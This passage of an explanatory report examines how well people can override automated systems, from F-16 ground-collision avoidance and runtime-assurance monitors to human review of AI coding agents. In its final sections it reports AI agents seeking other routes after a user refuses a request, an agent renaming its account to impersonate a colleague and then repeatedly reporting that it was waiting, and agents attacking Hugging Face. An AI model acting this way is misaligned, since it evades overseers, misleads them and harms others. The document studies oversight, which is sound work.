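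The case for machine authority can be put as a comparison. Let c be the probability that a pilot who has enough time decides correctly, L the probability that she acts too late, and r the probability that the machine acts correctly. If every failure does the same harm, the machine should decide when

r > c × (1 − L).

Suppose the pilot is right 99 per cent of the time and the machine 95 per cent. Early in the take-off run, when she is late only 1 per cent of the time, she succeeds 98 per cent of the time and should keep the decision. Just before V1, if she is late half the time, she succeeds slightly less than 50 per cent of the time and the machine should decide. The decision should pass to the machine because she has less time to act, even though neither has become more or less competent.

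One objection is that the machine's 95 per cent may be wrong in the cases that matter. A faulty sensor could report an engine failure that has not happened, and an automatic stop at nearly 140 knots would be dangerous. The machine may also have no sensor for something the pilot can feel. In March 2017, a chartered MD-83 at Ypsilanti, Michigan, reached take-off speed, but its nose would not rise because one of its elevators had jammed. The captain rejected the take-off well above V1. The aircraft ran off the runway, but all 116 people on board survived. A machine that monitored only the engines and enforced the V1 rule would have continued the take-off, even though the aircraft could not fly.

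The other objection is that if the machine can overrule the pilot, she may be blamed for a decision she could not change. Madeleine Elish (2019) named this problem the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. US law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and gives her "final authority" over it. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, similarly argued that people responsible for safety must be in command.

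This is a good reason to reassign responsibility along with authority, but not to leave a decision to someone who cannot make it in time. A manufacturer that programmes the machine to decide should be responsible for how it decides. The sensor objection is harder to answer, and it limits Inagaki's argument to decisions where designers can show that the machine detects the danger reliably and that a false activation does little harm.

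### The F-16's last-second recovery

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) nearly meets those conditions. It prevents pilots from flying undamaged F-16 fighters into the ground, which typically happens because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious from high acceleration. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

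Niedober, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that a Pentagon analysis in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of these accidents had not changed despite many ground-warning systems. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond in the wrong direction.

Auto GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain and continually predicts its path. It compares this path with the ground ahead, and if a collision is imminent it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked their requirements:

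1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose comes last because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 98 per cent of these crashes when switched on, and pilots leave it on for 99 per cent of their flying. It would prevent about 97 per cent overall, whereas a version that could prevent every crash, but annoys pilots so much that they leave it on only 80 per cent of the time, would prevent 80 per cent.

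To find out what pilots would accept, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a maximum-effort pull-up could still clear the ground. Earlier systems had set their threshold by height, but a time threshold works better because a height that is ample in level flight can be far too little in a steep dive.

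The engineers' allowances for error must also fit within the 1.5 seconds. An F-16 losing height at 150 m/s descends 225 metres in that time, so allowing for a 30-metre error in the terrain map uses 0.2 seconds. Allowances for errors in the aircraft's position and its predicted pull-up have to fit into the remaining 1.3 seconds. If they did not fit, the developers would have to accept either nuisance activations or missed crashes, and they rank avoiding nuisance activations above preventing crashes.

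Auto GCAS can start a recovery without the pilot's consent, but she can override it. This suits the emergency well, because an unconscious pilot will not use the override and an alert one can use it if the system activates in error. The remaining danger is a disoriented pilot who is sure that the recovery is wrong. She has almost no time to check, and a mistaken override would probably kill her, whereas a needless pull-up would usually only interrupt her manoeuvre. By the break-even condition, she should nearly always let the recovery finish.

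### Do pilots trust it?

Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests and its pull-up, which resembled the one they had learned in training. Two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, which pilots said helped them anticipate it.

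*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that pilots said Auto GCAS did not activate sooner than they would have pulled up themselves. Niedober and colleagues asked engineers and pilots how much automation they would be comfortable with on a 10-level scale, and 80 per cent of the engineers and 65 per cent of the pilots chose the level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did.

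These papers come from one research project, which included staff from the organisations that developed and tested the system. The pilots in the studies had far more experience with it than ordinary pilots would. Members of the group later surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots, whose trust also depended on how reliable they thought the system was. But surveys of trust cannot show how pilots behave in the air.

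Too much trust could be as harmful as too little. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes Auto GCAS will always save her may fly more aggressively, and could use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground she can go. Koltai and colleagues report that some decision-makers thought good pilots did not crash and so did not need such protection. To win them over, supporters presented Auto GCAS as an improvement for combat as well as safety, which may have encouraged this kind of flying.

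### The record of saves

Auto GCAS entered service in 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it had saved four pilots by the time engineers and test pilots met one of them, an allied trainee who had lost consciousness in an F-16. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* also recounts his case. Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot who blacked out in a high-speed manoeuvre. Auto GCAS began to level the wings and raise the nose, and he regained consciousness in time to pull up harder himself.

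After a save in July 2020, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by the automatic ground collision avoidance system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* raises the count to 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin now claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, a total it repeated when it announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) says that work to expand and upgrade the system continues.

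These totals are good evidence that Auto GCAS saves lives, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died without it. They do not give a success rate, because none of them includes the equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths matches a design goal based on past accidents, not a rate measured in service. Even if no equipped F-16 had ever hit the ground, 12 successes out of 12 would show only that the success rate is at least about 78 per cent, by the formula used earlier for trials with no failures. The totals also omit needless activations, which are needed to weigh the system's benefits against its harms.

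### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a more complex controller and takes over when a safety boundary is near. Here the complex controller is a human pilot, but it could also be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) makes the general case that engineers need to verify only the monitor and a basic backup controller, and can then let a sophisticated controller operate freely inside the boundary.

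For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the monitor could start to brake when

distance ≤ v × δ + v²/2a + margin

where δ is the monitor's own delay. This is the enlarged set from the previous section, with the monitor's fraction of a second in place of a person's several seconds. The monitor can therefore wait much longer than a human supervisor before it intervenes, which also makes a needless intervention less likely.

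The weakness is that someone has to define the boundary correctly. At 30 m/s, a monitor designed for braking at 8 m/s² would not brake until the obstacle was about 56 metres away (not counting the delay and the margin). If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it will still be travelling at 21 m/s (76 km/h) when it hits the obstacle, even though the monitor worked exactly as its designers had verified. If they always assumed a wet road, the car would brake needlessly early on dry ones.

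A boundary also covers only the dangers that its designers included and the machine can measure. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, so it cannot be expected to avoid a new mast missing from the database. A related system for preventing collisions between aircraft has flown successfully in tests. But according to AFRL, when it was otherwise ready for service it still lacked a suitable data link, so the aircraft could not share their positions.

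Runtime assurance therefore moves some of the human judgement from pilots to design engineers. This helps because engineers have months to think about the boundary and can test it. But one design mistake will affect every vehicle that shares the design, as the reliance on a single sensor did in the 737 MAX.

### Matching the response to the failure

The right response to an override-impaired region depends on why override fails there.

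| What tests show | Response | What the response can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| People choose correctly but act too late | More time: earlier requests, lower speed | People treat early requests as false alarms |
| People act in time but cannot move the system enough | More authority: cap the machine's force, or add a control for the faulty function alone | People can also overpower a correct machine |
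| People have the time and the means but misjudge the machine | Better information: displays of intent and limits, varied practice, checks before a protection is disabled | People rely on a display that is wrong |
| No one could act in time, or the person may be unable to respond, and the machine can detect the danger reliably | Automatic protection, with a deliberate override | The protection acts on bad data, or people take more risks |
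| Neither the person nor the machine is reliable | No operation in those conditions | People lose the service, or find ways around the ban |

Problems in some regions of the worked map have more than one cause. In the high-workload row, slow operators need more time, while those who never respond need automatic protection. At low workload, operators with 12 seconds interfere with manoeuvres they don't understand. A display that explains the manoeuvre is better than taking away their brake.

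Designers are most likely to resist "no operation" as a response, but it is sometimes the only safe one. If heavy snow blinds both the car's camera and its driver, a better alert will not help either of them see. The car can refuse to start automated driving when snow is forecast, or leave the road before the snow gets too heavy. This works only if the car can recognise the conditions while it still has somewhere safe to stop.

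## How well can people override AI agents that act in software?

An AI agent working in software can be hard to override because it can take hundreds of steps while nobody is watching, and its mistakes often look like finished work. Stopping it is usually easier than ending automated driving, because most software can stop anywhere, while a car needs a safe place to stop. People can also undo much of what software does.

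In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) define an agent as a component that is built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and can reason and use tools by itself. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to read a file, run a command or send a message. Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug sets the goal, and the agent chooses which files to change and which tests to run. Some runs are long, and Luo and Leon-Garcia cite one that lasted 25 hours.

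### Before, during or after

A person can approve or veto an action before the agent takes it, stop the agent while it is running, or reverse the result afterwards. Reversal has no real equivalent in a vehicle, because nobody can undo a crash.

| Override | Speed | Volume | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve beforehand | The agent waits, so a slow answer usually costs only time | Every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention | Most valuable for actions that nobody can undo |
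| Interrupt a run | The person must notice the error before the harmful step | One person can follow only a few runs | Prevents only the steps the agent has not yet taken |
| Reverse the result | The person has until someone relies on the result | She has to find every change the agent made | Impossible for leaked data or a message someone has read |

Approval helps only if the person can tell what she is approving. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that she has no meaningful control if she receives the wrong evidence or steps in after the change that matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an example of poor evidence. A request to run the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the request does not show.

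A user who refuses an agent's request blocks only that request, and has to interrupt the run to end the task. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), developers design agents to look for another way to finish a task after a refusal. An agent can also do more than the user intended while staying within its permissions.

### What users do with permission requests

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Like the takeover rate of a fleet of automated cars, this figure does not measure how often people make mistakes. If one request in 100 were harmful, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 99 per cent.

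Users can also grant blanket approval, which lets the agent act without asking. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites this pattern as a sign that approval habits change with experience.

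Experienced users may have moved from checking each step to watching the whole run. But users who review each step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. People also stop agents for harmless reasons, such as slowness. The figures come from the developer of one product and do not measure how many harmful actions users let through.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some reports involved both). Some users switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Like crash investigations, these reports cannot show how risky automatic approval is in general.

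The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit more than growing trust. A tool that widened an agent's permissions after many approvals in a row could be responding to the user's tiredness. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring. They mostly reviewed finished work, though they also set limits beforehand and planned tasks with the agent.

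### Reviewing work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

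Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. They ran some checks of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often chose checks that could not expose the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

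The results show where the chain behind a correct override broke. Participants looked for a problem relevant to the task in 40 of the 71 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35, recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the defect in 26. (They fixed the other two by other routes.) As a product of the four steps, this is

0.56 × 0.88 × 0.86 × 0.87 ≈ 0.37.

The weakest step by far was deciding what to test.

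Visible failures seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result is suggestive at best. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

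Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair, so this does not prove that slowing down would help. The success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the overall rate of 39 per cent depends on which defects the researchers planted.

### How much review does a target require?

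Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much human review 16 agent systems would need to reach a chosen reliability. The agents answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold went to a notional reviewer. If a share c of answers skips review and is right with probability a, and the reviewer gets the rest right with probability h, then overall reliability is

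R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To reach a target of 76 per cent, however, a person had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. This is probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. If people picked answers to review at random, they would need to review nearly half of each agent's answers, allowing for the 5-point margin that the researchers added when setting the threshold.

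The weak point is h, the reviewers' success rate, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90 per cent and did not measure. Each 10-point drop in h would lower overall reliability by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Sonnet 5. Reviewers may well do worse than assumed, because the threshold sends them the harder cases. They would be checking finished answers about past events, which is easier than stopping an agent partway through a task.

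### One reviewer, many agents

Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose 40 agents each send 15 requests an hour, and one reviewer can give them 45 minutes of real attention in that hour, or 2,700 seconds. If each request takes 20 seconds to examine properly, the share she can examine is

2,700 / (40 × 15 × 20) = 0.225.

She can examine 135 of the 600 requests in an eight-hour day, and the other 465 either wait or go through unread. If they wait, she will need almost 28 more hours to clear them, so her employer will be tempted to let them through.

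She could also glance at every request for 4.5 seconds or examine only the ones that software ranks as riskiest. The table compares these choices using assumed catch rates.

| How she spends the 45 minutes | Harmful requests she looks at | Share of those she catches | Harmful requests she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 random requests, 20 seconds each | 22.5% | 90% | 20% |
| All 600 requests, 4.5 seconds each | 100% | 15% | 15% |
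| The 135 riskiest, 20 seconds each | 80% | 90% | 72% |

All the inputs are illustrative. Ranking gives by far the best result here, but only because the example assumes that it shows her 80 per cent of the harmful requests. A ranking no better than chance would give the same result as the first row.

A reviewer's capacity changes during the day, but Conklin, Gao and North (2026) argue in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* that systems which select events for review usually treat it as constant. Their example is a submarine technician who must watch for cyberattacks while the crew is tracking nearby ships. They propose sending the technician fewer low-value alerts at busy times, and requiring some reviews even when the software rates them unnecessary, so that the technician stays in practice. They have not tested this, and their central claim is, by their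 own description, a hypothesis that data from the vessel can predict when people will review badly.

### Finding out too late

Even with enough time, a reviewer can act only on what she knows about. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, seven days after the attack had ended. By then, even a perfect stop button could have prevented only further attacks. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and a different organisation, OpenAI, traced its likely source at least four days later. One incident cannot show how long such delays usually last.

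When people learn of an agent's error late, they can override it only by reversing what the agent did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

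Wang and colleagues also used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs, though no human has checked its judgements. It judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it found that the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it. Errors typically entered about 18 per cent of the way through a run, so someone who checks only the final result may have to trace back a long way. Almost none of the runs changed anything outside the agent's own workspace, so they provide little evidence about the hardest reversals, such as recovering a payment that has already gone out.

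### Cockpits, cars and code

An operator can pause a program, unlike an aircraft in flight, and can often copy its state, think for an hour and resume. This removes much of the time pressure that pilots and drivers face, provided that someone notices the problem and that pausing does not leave a change half made.

However, mistakes are harder to notice in software than in a vehicle. A pilot feels the control column push against her and a driver feels the car drift, but code that ignores refunds gives no such cue. Agents can also repeat one mistake in many places. If 50 agents share a faulty instruction and each makes a change every 10 seconds, a person who needs a minute to stop them will have 300 changes to find and undo.

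Researchers have tested only some of the findings from vehicles and plants on people who supervise agents.

| Earlier finding | Evidence from the agent studies above |
|---|---|
| People miss errors that nothing announces | One laboratory study of 36 people |
| Attention fades after the machine works well | The same study, but with very few people |
| People pay less attention to frequent requests | Usage figures and users' own accounts, without a measured miss rate |
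| Skills decline without practice | Users' own impressions |
| A person who has been doing something else is slow to take over | Assumed |
| False alarms lead people to override correct actions | Assumed |

Carmakers commonly monitor where drivers look, but this remedy may not work for people supervising software agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, neither gaze nor heart measurements reliably distinguished people who fixed a defect from those who missed it.

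The agent studies also provide much more evidence about missed overrides than about wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding aim of oversight as stopping an AI system's errors while leaving its good work alone. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) could measure both missed and wrong overrides, because its simulated agent attempts actions the task requires as well as actions that go beyond the user's request, and researchers can count how often people block each kind.
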